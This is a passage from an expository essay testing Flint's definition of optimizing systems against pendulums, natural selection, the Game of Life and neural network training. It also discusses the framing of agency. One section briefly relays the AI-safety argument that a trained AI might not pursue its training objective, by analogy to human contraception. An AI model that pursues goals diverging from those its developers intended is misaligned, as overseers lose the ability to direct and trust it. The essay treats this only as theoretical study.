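The second bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. If g is greater than c, the product therefore rises until the shares are equal, and its negative is a Lyapunov function. If g equals c, the population cycles, every mixture is chain recurrent, and Conley's function is constant. So a population in which no colour is best can still have a quantity that always rises, but this quantity measures how evenly the colours are mixed, not how well the lizards are doing.

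### Where the ball's attractor comes from

At the level of atoms, as an earlier section explained, Liouville's theorem rules out any shrinkage from basin to target in an isolated system. A pendulum shows exactly what has to change before an attractor can appear. Let θ be its angle from hanging straight down, ω its angular velocity, g the strength of gravity and l the length of the string. Without friction,

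dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ.

Suppose the starting states of many copies of the pendulum fill a small patch of the plane of θ and ω. The proportional growth rate of the patch's area is the rate at which dθ/dt changes with θ plus the rate at which dω/dt changes with ω. Both rates are zero, so the patch changes shape but keeps its area. Caltech's *The Language of Dynamical Systems* concludes that such a system has no attractors, since an attracting resting point would have to shrink the patch's area to zero.

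Friction adds a term −γω to the second equation. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, calculates that the rate of change of area is now −γ. Nearly every starting state now leads to the bottom. If γ is 0.1 per second, the patch shrinks by a factor of about 400 in a minute, or 8.7 bits, and by 43 bits in five minutes. The set of high peaks in the *folA* landscape was about 10.5 bits smaller than its basin. Air molecules jostling the pendulum eventually stop the shrinking, but by then the reduction is much larger than the one for *folA*. Requiring narrower targets would therefore exclude evolution before it excluded the pendulum.

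A pendulum with friction seems to violate Liouville's theorem only because its equations leave out the molecules that take up its energy. The lecture series The Theoretical Minimum (2007) makes the general point that when we ignore details, such as those behind friction, several paths can lead to the same final state. If we sealed the pendulum in a box and tracked every molecule, different starting states would never merge. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, the box would eventually return as close as we like to almost any state it started in. Every state would then be chain recurrent, and Conley's function would be constant.

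Selection among the bacteria in the flask, like the pendulum, has an attractor only if the description omits part of the system. Whether a mixture starts with 1 per cent or 50 per cent of type A, it ends up almost entirely A, but the two outcomes count as the same state only because the description includes the shares of each type and leaves out the heat, waste and dead cells.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby went further in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), arguing that every isolated, deterministic system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. His argument, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, is that systems in general go to equilibrium and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system going to equilibrium passes from many possible states to few. It leaves some states and keeps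 others, which Ashby calls selection in a purely objective sense.

The first step of Ashby's argument depends on the system's rule. Suppose a system has four states, and its rule sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 4 to 3, and leaves 3 where it is. Every starting state ends at 3, as Ashby says. Now suppose the rule sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leaves 4 where it is. State 4 is an equilibrium, but no other state reaches it, because no two states share a successor. The same is true of the states of an isolated mechanical system when it is described in full. Ashby's argument therefore needs a description that merges states, as happens when the description leaves out the heat.

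The step from equilibrium to organisms is weaker still. A hot iron bar also leaves most of its states and keeps a few, without producing anything that reproduces or inherits. Ashby's selection is sorting, as when waves sort pebbles. However, the page quotes a 1961 handout in which Ashby guards against one way to cheat by refusing to count a system as more organized merely because someone has enlarged its list of possible states. This also rules out padding the state space with dummy dimensions.

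### Testing Flint's own exclusions

Flint gives four examples of systems that do not optimize, to show that the definition excludes some systems. We have already seen that the billiard balls and the satellite can qualify if they are described differently, and so can the other two.

| System | Flint's reason for excluding it | Description under which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls in motion | A push changes where they stop | The target is every state in which all the balls are still |
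| Satellite | A push leaves it in a new orbit | Thin air slows it, and the target is wreckage on the ground |
| Capped bottle of water | The target is as large as the basin | Someone shakes the bottle, and the target is water settled at the bottom |
| The whole universe | Nearly every state is already in the target | The measure gives each large-scale condition equal weight |

Of these, the satellite is the hardest to admit, because admitting it means adding a physical process instead of relabelling the states. In a vacuum, its motion preserves volume just as the frictionless pendulum's does, so it has no attractor under any choice of target. Flint also uses the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, perhaps because the term has both a loose and a strict sense. Caltech's notes apply it to every repeating loop of the frictionless pendulum, although a push moves the pendulum to a different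 loop. They then describe an *attracting* limit cycle in a pendulum with friction and a regular driving force. The University of Rhode Island's *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* lists limit cycles only among the attractors of systems whose volume contracts. A satellite in a vacuum has a limit cycle only in the loose sense, which does not make it an optimizing system.

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions based on improbability. Water kept in a bottle has far fewer possible arrangements than water that could be anywhere, yet nobody would call the cap an optimizer. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and that a molecule placed outside would not go back in.

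That reply excludes some capable agents as well as bottle caps. One reader of the essay imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once something disturbs the position. Its target is the same size as its basin, so Flint's definition excludes it, however good it is at preventing disturbances. A population under selection for its present form differs because it returns to that form if an experimenter shifts its average trait.

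### The empty board

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's terms to a simpler world than ours, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell stays alive at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Different boards can lead to the same next board under these rules, so attractors here don't require heat to flow into parts of the system that the description leaves out.

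The essay finds counterparts for several of Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, stays unchanged on its own but does not survive most collisions, so it resembles the bottle cap. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, resembles the satellite because it does not recover its course if a collision redirects it. An eater destroys gliders that reach it along certain paths and then regains its shape. It corresponds to the ball in the valley because many boards lead to the one in which only the eater is left.

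Counting the empty board as an optimizing system would let in every finite pattern, including the block, according to a correction to the essay. The empty board at first seemed to qualify because a lone live cell added to it has no live neighbours and dies, leaving the board empty again. But the same is true of the empty space around *any* finite pattern. If each of 100 well-separated places on an empty board may or may not hold one live cell, all 2¹⁰⁰ possible boards are empty one step later, so the empty board scores 100 bits. A board with a block far from those places also scores 100 bits.

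One commenter accepts this result and proposes handling it by splitting systems into independent parts. If two planets are about to collide 20 light-years from Earth, a universe that contains them and us moves robustly toward their collision, whatever people here do, but we can treat the planets as one system and Earth as another. Likewise, we can split the board with a block into a block that does nothing and a space that clears itself.

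This rule is useful for evolution too, because it stops us from counting many weak optimizers as one strong one. A thousand marbles in a thousand separate bowls can recover from thousands of different pushes, but they are only a thousand copies of one marble and its bowl. The bacteria in a flask can't be separated like this, because they compete for the same sugar, and the success of one type reduces the share of the others. But the rule can't exclude the thousand bits that heat conduction adds, because the flask's temperature changes how fast the cells grow and so isn't independent of selection.

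### Attempts to keep the ball out

Philosophers met the same problem decades before Flint. In their terms, a goal-directed system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances on the way. These correspond roughly to Flint's broad basin and robustness. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of mammalian blood, whose water content stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the equilibrium problem.

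Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to exclude cases like the ball in the bowl. He conceded that "goal-directed" would otherwise apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. He therefore proposed that a goal-directed system must depend on variables that can vary independently of one another. Bedau considers which variables Nagel might have meant and finds a problem with each answer.

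| Possible condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| The restoring forces also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
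| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they match each disturbance with a correction |
| Those forces are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble qualifies, because smashing the bowl ends the balance |

Nagel introduced the last condition in a reply to critics. His example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. When the arms are detached from the engine, they can have any spread at any engine speed. The balance therefore depends on how someone has connected the parts, not on laws of nature alone. Bedau answers that the marble's balance also depends on an arrangement of parts, because the bowl must be intact.

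An evolving population would satisfy some of these conditions. For example, mutations in *rho* and mutations in *rpoB* could each restore the growth of *E. coli* at high temperature, which gives a population two ways to recover. But whenever the population satisfies a condition that an ideal marble fails, a slightly more complicated pendulum satisfies it too. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, and attributes the failure to the attempt to leave out value.

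Nagel was not certain that nature contains a sharp line between goal-directed systems and others. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes his remark that people before Newton regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that the same system may count as goal-directed or not depending on how we view it. Bedau rejects the idea that a system is goal-directed only relative to human interests, since undiscovered forms of life would then have no goals, and a marble would gain a goal if someone cared about it. Those objections have less force against Flint's definition, because although the observer chooses the states, the target and the measure, whether the marble then reaches the target does not depend on whether anyone cares.

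The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished processes by what causes them to reach an end state instead of how they behave. His paper *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (Mayr, 1974) was part of a debate in which biologists wanted to describe organisms as purposeful without implying that evolution follows a plan. Mayr called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end simply by following physical laws, such as a rock falling or a red-hot iron bar cooling to room temperature. He called them "teleonomic" if a program, such as the instructions in DNA, directs them.

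Mayr's requirement of a program excludes the ball, but it also excludes natural selection, because no program contains the result that selection will reach. A tree's growth would be teleonomic, but the evolution of trees would not. The requirement also separates cases in which the states change identically. A program directs the change if a breeder follows written instructions to breed lighter moths, but not if birds remove the darker moths at the same rates as the breeder would, even though the allele frequencies follow the same path in both cases. Mayr's distinction may be the right one for some purposes, but it cannot repair a definition that classifies systems only by how their states change.

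### Grading systems instead

The remaining responses accept that the ball is an optimizer. *Defining optimization* describes attractors as optimizers and reserves the more interesting class for agents. If we take agents to be systems that model the world and plan, natural selection is not one, because it has no model of the future. The ball and evolution would then both be optimizers of the less interesting kind, and distinguishing between them would require another criterion.

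The biologist Daniel McShea argues in *Upper-directed systems* (2012) that goal-directed systems, including thermostats, torpedoes, organisms and the evolutionary process, share one organization, in which a small entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. For a bacterium swimming toward food, the larger structure is the gradient of food in the water. For an evolving lineage, it is the surrounding ecology. In *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016), McShea adds that persistence and plasticity arise when the entity is partly free to wander and partly directed. This makes goal-directedness look like a matter of degree. This account also suits populations, because mutation makes them wander and their surroundings determine which changes last. McShea and Babcock also question other sharp divisions, such as the one between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that cannot.

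McShea's account seems to admit the ball, since gravity acts on it everywhere in the bowl. But it excludes trends that arise purely from probability or geometry, so a shaken box of coins has no goal of half heads, and a genome without selection has no goal of five ones. It also requires the directing structure to last much longer than the changes it directs. This is close to the previous section's condition that a fixed target makes sense only if the population can reach the optimum before the optimum moves.

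Flint grades systems on robustness, duality and retargetability. A ball in a valley is not very robust. It recovers from a change in position or velocity, but not from a wall across its path. If we add a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the wall, so the system withstands more kinds of change. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a single altered memory cell might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate, whereas a tree has no such division.

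These scales distinguish evolution from the ball better than the basic definition does, and they also distinguish natural selection from breeding.

| Scale | Ball in a bowl | Natural selection | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recovers from pushes, but not from a broken bowl | Can recover from many deaths and harmful mutations, but not from extinction or a lack of useful variation | Similar, and the breeder can also repair some damage |
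| Duality | Low, since neither the bowl nor the ball does the work alone | Low, since organisms are part of one another's surroundings | High, since the breeder chooses and the animals change |
| Retargetability | Low, since someone must tilt or reshape the bowl | Varies, since a new food, drug or predator can change what selection favours | High, since the breeder only has to choose another trait |

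The answer in the last row depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Flint asks whether a *microscopic* change can give the system a new target. The soot that changed which moths survived in Manchester was not a microscopic change. But if the state of a laboratory experiment includes the incubator, a slight turn of its dial can select for growth in heat instead of growth at 37 °C. If the state includes a breeder, a small change in the breeder's brain may be enough to change the target.

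Retargetability alone does not exclude the ball either. We could put a steel marble between two electromagnets and choose its destination with a switch. The Game of Life essay distinguishes such cases by degree of retargetability, which depends on how many targets are available and how small a change redirects the system. The switch offers two targets, while selection can lead a population toward darker wings, deeper beaks or resistance to a drug, but only if mutation can supply the necessary variants.

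The same essay suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because a change that gives a system a new target is also a disturbance that the system fails to withstand. Its example is a pattern that works as a computer, which gives a different answer when its input changes and so cannot also be robust to those changes. Likewise, if smoke can retarget the moths from pale to dark, then paleness is not a target that is robust to smoke. An observer who wants to credit selection with both properties has to say which changes count as disturbances and which count as new instructions, even though nobody is instructing a wild population.

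## Does gradient descent fit the definition better than natural selection?

Whether neural network training fits the definition depends on how we describe the system, as it does for evolution. Training looks like a much clearer case than evolution because it uses the same method as Flint's main example of an optimizing system, a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers instead of one.

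A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into an output, such as a guess at what the picture shows. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. If w is the list of all the weights and L(w) is the loss, each step of gradient descent replaces w with

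w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L(w), the gradient, lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most developers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which saves time but adds noise. This version is stochastic gradient descent.

### Weights, functions and loss

We can describe a network in training by its weights, by the function it computes, or by its loss. These correspond roughly to genotype, phenotype and fitness, with low loss in place of high fitness.

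Take a tiny network with two weights, a and b, which turns an input x into the output

a × max(0, bx).

Suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 6. As long as b is positive, the product ab determines the function, and the loss is (ab − 6)². The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (600, 0.01) all compute the same function and have a loss of zero.

If training has reached (2, 3) and someone changes the first weight to 3, the output rises to 9. Gradient descent then brings it back to 6. But with small steps it also keeps a² − b² constant, so the weights end up at about (2.45, 2.45) instead of (2, 3). The network therefore recovers if the target is the function, but not if it is the original pair of weights. Similarly, the ten-site genome recovered its number of ones but usually not its sequence.

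Large networks have far more ways to change their weights without changing the function they compute. For example, we can split a unit whose output weight is 6 into two copies whose output weights add up to 6, such as 1 and 5, or −100 and 106. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes the resulting sets of weights, on which the slope of the loss is zero everywhere. These sets gain dimensions as a network gets wider. They resemble the neutral networks of genotypes that a population can drift through, except that on some of them a small change to the weights can let gradient descent start reducing the loss again.

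Gradient descent differs from evolution in several ways. A training run usually has one list of weights at a time, while a population contains many genotypes, so a network's loss corresponds to the fitness of one organism rather than mean fitness. Once the training examples are fixed, the function a network computes fully determines its loss, whereas a phenotype's fitness also depends on its environment and competitors. Gradient descent calculates a useful change for every weight, while mutations arise whether or not they help.

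Functions also lack dynamics of their own. In the tiny network, the product s = ab changes at a rate proportional to

−(s − 6)(a² + b²).

Two networks with weights (1, 5) and (√5, √5) compute the same function, but the first learns 2.6 times as fast. Organisms with the same phenotype can also evolve differently, because their genotypes give them access to different mutations. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that functions are nevertheless the natural level for a statistical theory of learning, but such a theory must still account for how many weight settings produce each function.

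### Weights that never settle

The square-root program stops when the slope is almost zero. Large networks often don't reach such a point in training. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each learning rate the loss levelled off, but the gradient over the whole training set stayed about as large as before. Even in a run of 300 passes through the data, the gradient did not shrink, and they saw no clear progress after about the fiftieth pass. They found the same pattern with a language model. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the gradient could fall to zero.

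*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) later found the same split. The gradient shrank during training on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, hardly shrank for GPT-2, and grew on ImageNet.

The loss can stop falling while there is still a slope to descend. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one way this happens with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent settles at a minimum. At 0.04, each step overshoots, and θ₁ and θ₂ eventually jump among a few points forever. The loss jumps with them, but its average over time is constant. Their explanation for real networks is that the distribution of weights settles down even though the weights don't. Similarly, harmful mutations can keep an evolving population below a peak that selection keeps pushing it toward.

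A single list of weights is therefore a poor target for such a network, though the region the weights keep visiting might be a good one. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers only changes in the average loss. It doesn't show that the loss is low, or that training from different starting weights leads to the same region. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) questions whether weights generally have a single long-run distribution. It studies the learned function instead, some of whose statistical properties can settle regardless of the starting weights.

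*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) derives explicit formulas for these distributions by assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), real training noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which can make weights circulate around a resting point.

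Weights can also grow without limit during training. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained many small networks and found that some entered long channels in which the loss falls extremely slowly. In a typical channel, two units come to respond to the input in nearly the same way, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Their combined output is a tiny difference multiplied by a huge number, and this product approaches a definite limit. After an ordinary training run, such a network seems to have reached a flat minimum, and its loss is about as low as that of networks that have reached one. The function it computes converges, although its weights don't approach any finite point. Conley's theorem does not directly cover this case, because the space of possible weights is unbounded.

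### How large is the target?

Machine-learning researchers often use "basin" for the region of low loss around a trained network. In Flint's terms, that region is part of the target, and the basin is the much larger set of weights from which training reaches the target.

Many researchers have suspected that networks do better on new examples when their weights lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most measures of flatness depend on the particular weights as well as the function the network computes. In a common kind of network, you can multiply one layer of weights by any positive number and divide the next by the same number without changing any output. In the tiny network, this can turn (2, 3) into (600, 0.01), which raises the steepest curvature of the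 loss from 26 to about 720,000 even though the function is the same.

They also proved that in a network of this kind with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around a typical minimum has infinite volume. In the tiny network, for example, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 6. The strip gets thinner as one weight grows, but it never ends, and its area is infinite. If we measure states by volume, the target is infinitely large, so the formula that compares its size with the basin's gives no answer.

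The rescaled networks respond differently to further training. At a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2,000. It can stay at (2, 3), but at (600, 0.01) each step multiplies a tiny error in the output by about 700. An observer who records only the function each network computes cannot tell which one will recover from a small change to its weights.

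One way to avoid infinite volumes is to measure a region of weights by its probability under the random distribution that developers use to set weights before training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. It estimates the probability that random weights land in the region around the trained model where outputs stay nearly the same, defined as a relative entropy below 0.01 (using natural logarithms). The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or a target of about 1.2 billion bits.

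The set of high peaks in the *folA* landscape scored only about 10.5 bits, but that landscape has so few genotypes that no target there could score more than 18. The network's score also depends heavily on the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grows roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. Raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 1 would therefore remove about 100 million bits from the score without changing the network. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, and they don't know by how much. The method also leaves out equally good networks elsewhere in the space, so the score for "any network with a loss this low" would be smaller.

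Common RNA shapes can take over a population simply because mutation produces them often. The volume hypothesis is a similar proposal for neural networks. It holds that training finds functions that work well on new examples because a large share of the suitable weights produce them.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on networks small enough to study by sampling, with every weight either +1 or −1. They estimated how a typical network would perform if someone kept drawing weights at random until the network classified every training image correctly. The table compares this estimate with the result of gradient descent for one of their networks, which recognized handwritten digits.

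| Training images | Accuracy on new images, random weights that fit | Accuracy on new images, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

With only 30 images, gradient descent finds much better functions than a random choice among the weights that fit them. The gap usually narrows as the number of images grows, which suggests that the quality of the function then depends more on the map from weights to functions and less on gradient descent. These networks are far smaller than modern ones, where the balance could be different.

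Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give further evidence that the largest region is not always the best. They measured how far they could move a network's weights in 500 random directions before the loss became too high. Networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits also fit a 1 per cent sample of them. In the loss landscape of that sample, these networks occupied much smaller regions than networks trained on the sample alone, yet they did far better on new images. Training on the sample alone never found these smaller regions. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but it shrank those of the worse networks faster. So the target depends on the training data, much as the target of selection depends on the environment.

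### When selection is gradient ascent

Selection and gradient descent have a closer mathematical relationship than their different mechanisms suggest. If each type has a constant fitness wᵢ, its share of the population changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄).

Suppose three types have fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and make up 98, 1 and 1 per cent of the population. Ordinary gradient ascent on mean fitness would raise the share of the third type, lower that of the first by the same amount and leave the second unchanged. Selection raises both rare types, the third about twice as fast as the second. It takes the steepest route only under the Shahshahani metric, which measures distances between populations by dividing the square of each change in share by the share itself. Under this metric, any change to a share of zero is infinitely large, which fits the fact that selection cannot bring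 back a type that has disappeared.

The result fails when fitness depends on which types are common. In the field of trees, selection lowers mean fitness, so it can't be gradient ascent on mean fitness. In a population that cycles, selection can't be gradient ascent under any metric, because no score can keep rising around a loop.

A second link between natural selection and gradient descent comes from a 2021 analysis by Stephen Whitelam and colleagues. They studied a training method that randomly mutates a network's weights and accepts or rejects each mutation according to its effect on the loss. They showed that for very small mutations, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, and that its average over many runs follows gradient descent.

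A program that makes tiny random mutations to a model's weights and rejects every one that raises the loss moves in the same average direction as gradient descent, but far less efficiently. About half of the mutations raise the loss. The rest point at least partly downhill, and their sideways parts cancel on average. If each weight changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the average progress downhill is about 0.4σ per attempt. With a million weights, a typical mutation has a length of 1,000σ, so the average progress is only about 1/2,500 of that length, whereas a gradient descent step points entirely downhill. This approximation also requires tiny mutations, and natural ones are often too large, since a change to one DNA letter can disable a protein.

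The biologist Steven Frank proposed a broader link in 2025, based on an equation that George Price devised for any population whose members leave different numbers of descendants. If z is a trait and Δz is the difference between offspring and parent, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term is the effect of selection. If fitness rises steadily with the trait, the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness, so the population's variation plays the same role as the learning rate. The second term covers changes in transmission, such as mutation. Frank uses this division to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods in the form

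Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is whatever is changing, f is the push toward better performance, M rescales that push, b includes effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise.

This explains why evolution and training look alike over one step, but it can't show whether either has an attractor, since the Price equation holds exactly even for the lizards as they cycle. Flint's test concerns where many steps lead, so to apply it we need to know how f changes along the way.

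### Retargeting, recovery and separation

Training is much easier to retarget than natural selection. Replacing the minus sign in the update rule with a plus sign makes gradient descent increase the loss instead of reducing it. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in the training data gives an image classifier a different target with no change to the code. Both are tiny changes to a computer's memory, the kind of change Flint uses to judge retargetability. In nature, selection usually gets a new target only after a large change in the surroundings, such as soot darkening Manchester's trees.

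The comparison is less one-sided for recovery from disturbance. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports that a network's weights, when disturbed late in training, do not fully return to their original path. This could mean that the weights settle elsewhere along a flat direction, as in the tiny network, or that both paths are slowing down near points where the loss is not yet at a minimum. Either way, requiring a return to the original path is stricter than Flint's test if the target is low loss.

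Training is also more fragile than natural selection in some respects. One wrong character in the program can stop it, while a population can survive the death of any one of its members. Training is also an optimizing system only while it runs. Developers normally stop changing the weights before they release a network, and if someone then damages the weights, nothing repairs them. Selection continues as long as a varied population reproduces.

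In training, the engine of optimization is fairly easy to separate from the object being optimized, because a program calculates the changes and the weights undergo them. The separation isn't complete, since the program has to run data through the current weights to calculate the gradients. Still, we can replace one optimization algorithm with another without changing the loss function, which has no equivalent in natural selection when organisms are part of one another's environment.

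The choice of optimization method can decide which minimum a system reaches. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2025) studied a physical model in which soft disks push one another apart until their energy reaches a minimum. They compared an accurate calculation of the steepest path downhill with two popular optimization methods that take shortcuts. With more than about 64 disks, the shortcuts almost never led to the same minimum as the steepest path, even from identical starting points, though the final energies typically differed by only a few per cent. The study didn't test neural networks, but it shows that an objective function doesn't determine the basins of attraction by itself. After a change of method, the system can still reach a target defined as low energy, but usually not one defined as a particular arrangement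 of disks.

### Does evolution lack an objective?

Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI safety, once argued that these differences exclude evolution from the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Hubinger and colleagues themselves count evolution as an optimizer.

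Fowler's two main objections were that nothing in nature contains a written measure of fitness, and that evolution's direction depends on its current state, so it can cycle, as it does in the lizards. He compared this cycling to an artificial river that carries a ball round a loop. The objection he ranked weakest was that evolution is not a separate thing that does any optimizing.

A critic replied that an optimizer does not need a written objective. Someone who wants to calculate 1/√x can start with a rough estimate y and repeatedly replace it with

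y(1.5 − xy²/2).

For x = 4, an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.396, then 0.470, then 0.497, approaching the answer, 0.5. The program contains no measure of error, only a rule for the next step. Flint's square-root program, from the start of this reference, computes (x² − 2)² at every step but never uses it, so deleting that line would not affect the answer.

The critic suspected that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to exclude objectives that someone reads off the outcome, such as "be exactly this network". On this view, an objective counts if we can work it out by inspecting how the process operates, without running it to see where it ends. This rule is better than requiring a written formula, but evolution doesn't clearly satisfy it. We can inspect how bacteria compete for sugar, but we can't always find one quantity that their competition will increase.

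Cycles don't distinguish evolution from machine learning either. The critic's example was AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, so its best tactics could keep changing, like those of the Go program discussed earlier. Other commenters pointed to changing training data, which moves the minimum, and to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. The two networks can get stuck repeating the same sequence of changes in response to each other.

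A two-number version shows that gradient descent on a written objective can cycle. Let one player choose x to make the product xy as small as possible, while the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. If both follow the slope continuously,

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x,

so they circle the point (0, 0) at a constant distance. A push moves them to a different circle, as it does for the lizards' game when gains and losses are equal. With steps of finite size they spiral outward. The objective is explicit and constant, and each player does gradient descent or ascent correctly, but the system has no attractor.

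Fowler said that the reply had substantially reduced his confidence. He wrote that AlphaZero's training should count as optimization under any reasonable definition, and that he saw no fundamental reason why similar training on another game couldn't loop. He still distinguished the two cases because someone can find the rule for checkmate in the computer and edit it, while an environment holds no comparable record of what it selects for. This difference affects how easily a system can be retargeted, but not whether it converges.

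Training on fixed data with a fixed loss fits Flint's definition better than most evolution in the wild, if we describe training by loss or function rather than by weights. But this advantage comes mainly from the fixed data, which keeps the target steady. The target is also steady for a population of bacteria with constant fitnesses, and it may move when a model trains against a changing opponent.

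### Arguments from evolution to AI

Fowler worried about arguments that use evolution to predict how AI training will turn out. His critic answered that any two things differ in countless ways, and that a difference weakens an analogy only if the argument relies on the feature that differs.

One such argument is that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained on some objective might not end up pursuing it either. Evolution's lack of a written objective doesn't affect this argument, because the argument is about what selection produced. The critic argued that cycles matter little because human drives such as love and friendship came from stable pressures. Sotala's objection that the traits favoured by evolution kept changing is more relevant, because the argument depends on a steady pressure toward one goal. The inefficiency of random mutation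 would matter more to someone using evolution to estimate how much computing power training needs.

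## Are some descriptions better founded than others?

Whether a system counts as optimizing depends on the frame an observer first chooses, which consists of the states, the system's boundary, the target, the measure and the horizon. A verdict can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, just as speed can. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the seats and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone can convert one into the other. Neither is arbitrary, because observers who agree on a frame must also agree on the speed.

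By this standard, verdicts under Flint's definition are relative. Once observers agree on a frame, the dynamics determine whether the system reaches the target and recovers. Some verdicts also convert between frames. If a ten-site genome always returns to the phenotype with five ones, it also always returns to the set of 252 genotypes with five ones. But an observer who records only the number of ones cannot express the single genotype 1111100000 as a target. Physicists can use any frame for speed because they can always convert between frames. Verdicts under Flint's definition sometimes cannot be converted, so we need reasons for choosing one frame over another.

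### Agency and its frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agents. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, divide it into four conditions, and argue that each depends on a separate choice.

- **Boundary.** We can reasonably count a person using a stick as an agent with or without the stick.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But which part of a system counts as the source depends on the variables in the causal model.
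- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C can be described as aiming for 20 °C, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.
- **Adaptation.** A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Three of these choices carry over to optimization without agents. The choice of boundary still matters, for example for a satellite with thrusters. The goal becomes the target set. A target set containing every state corresponds to a zero reward, since every system reaches it and it scores zero bits. Adaptation becomes the choice of which perturbations the system must withstand. The source of action matters for duality but has no counterpart in Flint's basic definition, which applies to whole systems. Attractor definitions also require a measure and a horizon. *To Throw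 a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts the horizon among the choices that specify a level of description, and compares systems only when those choices match.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not an objective feature. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticizes approaches whose results vary with the level of agency an observer assumes.

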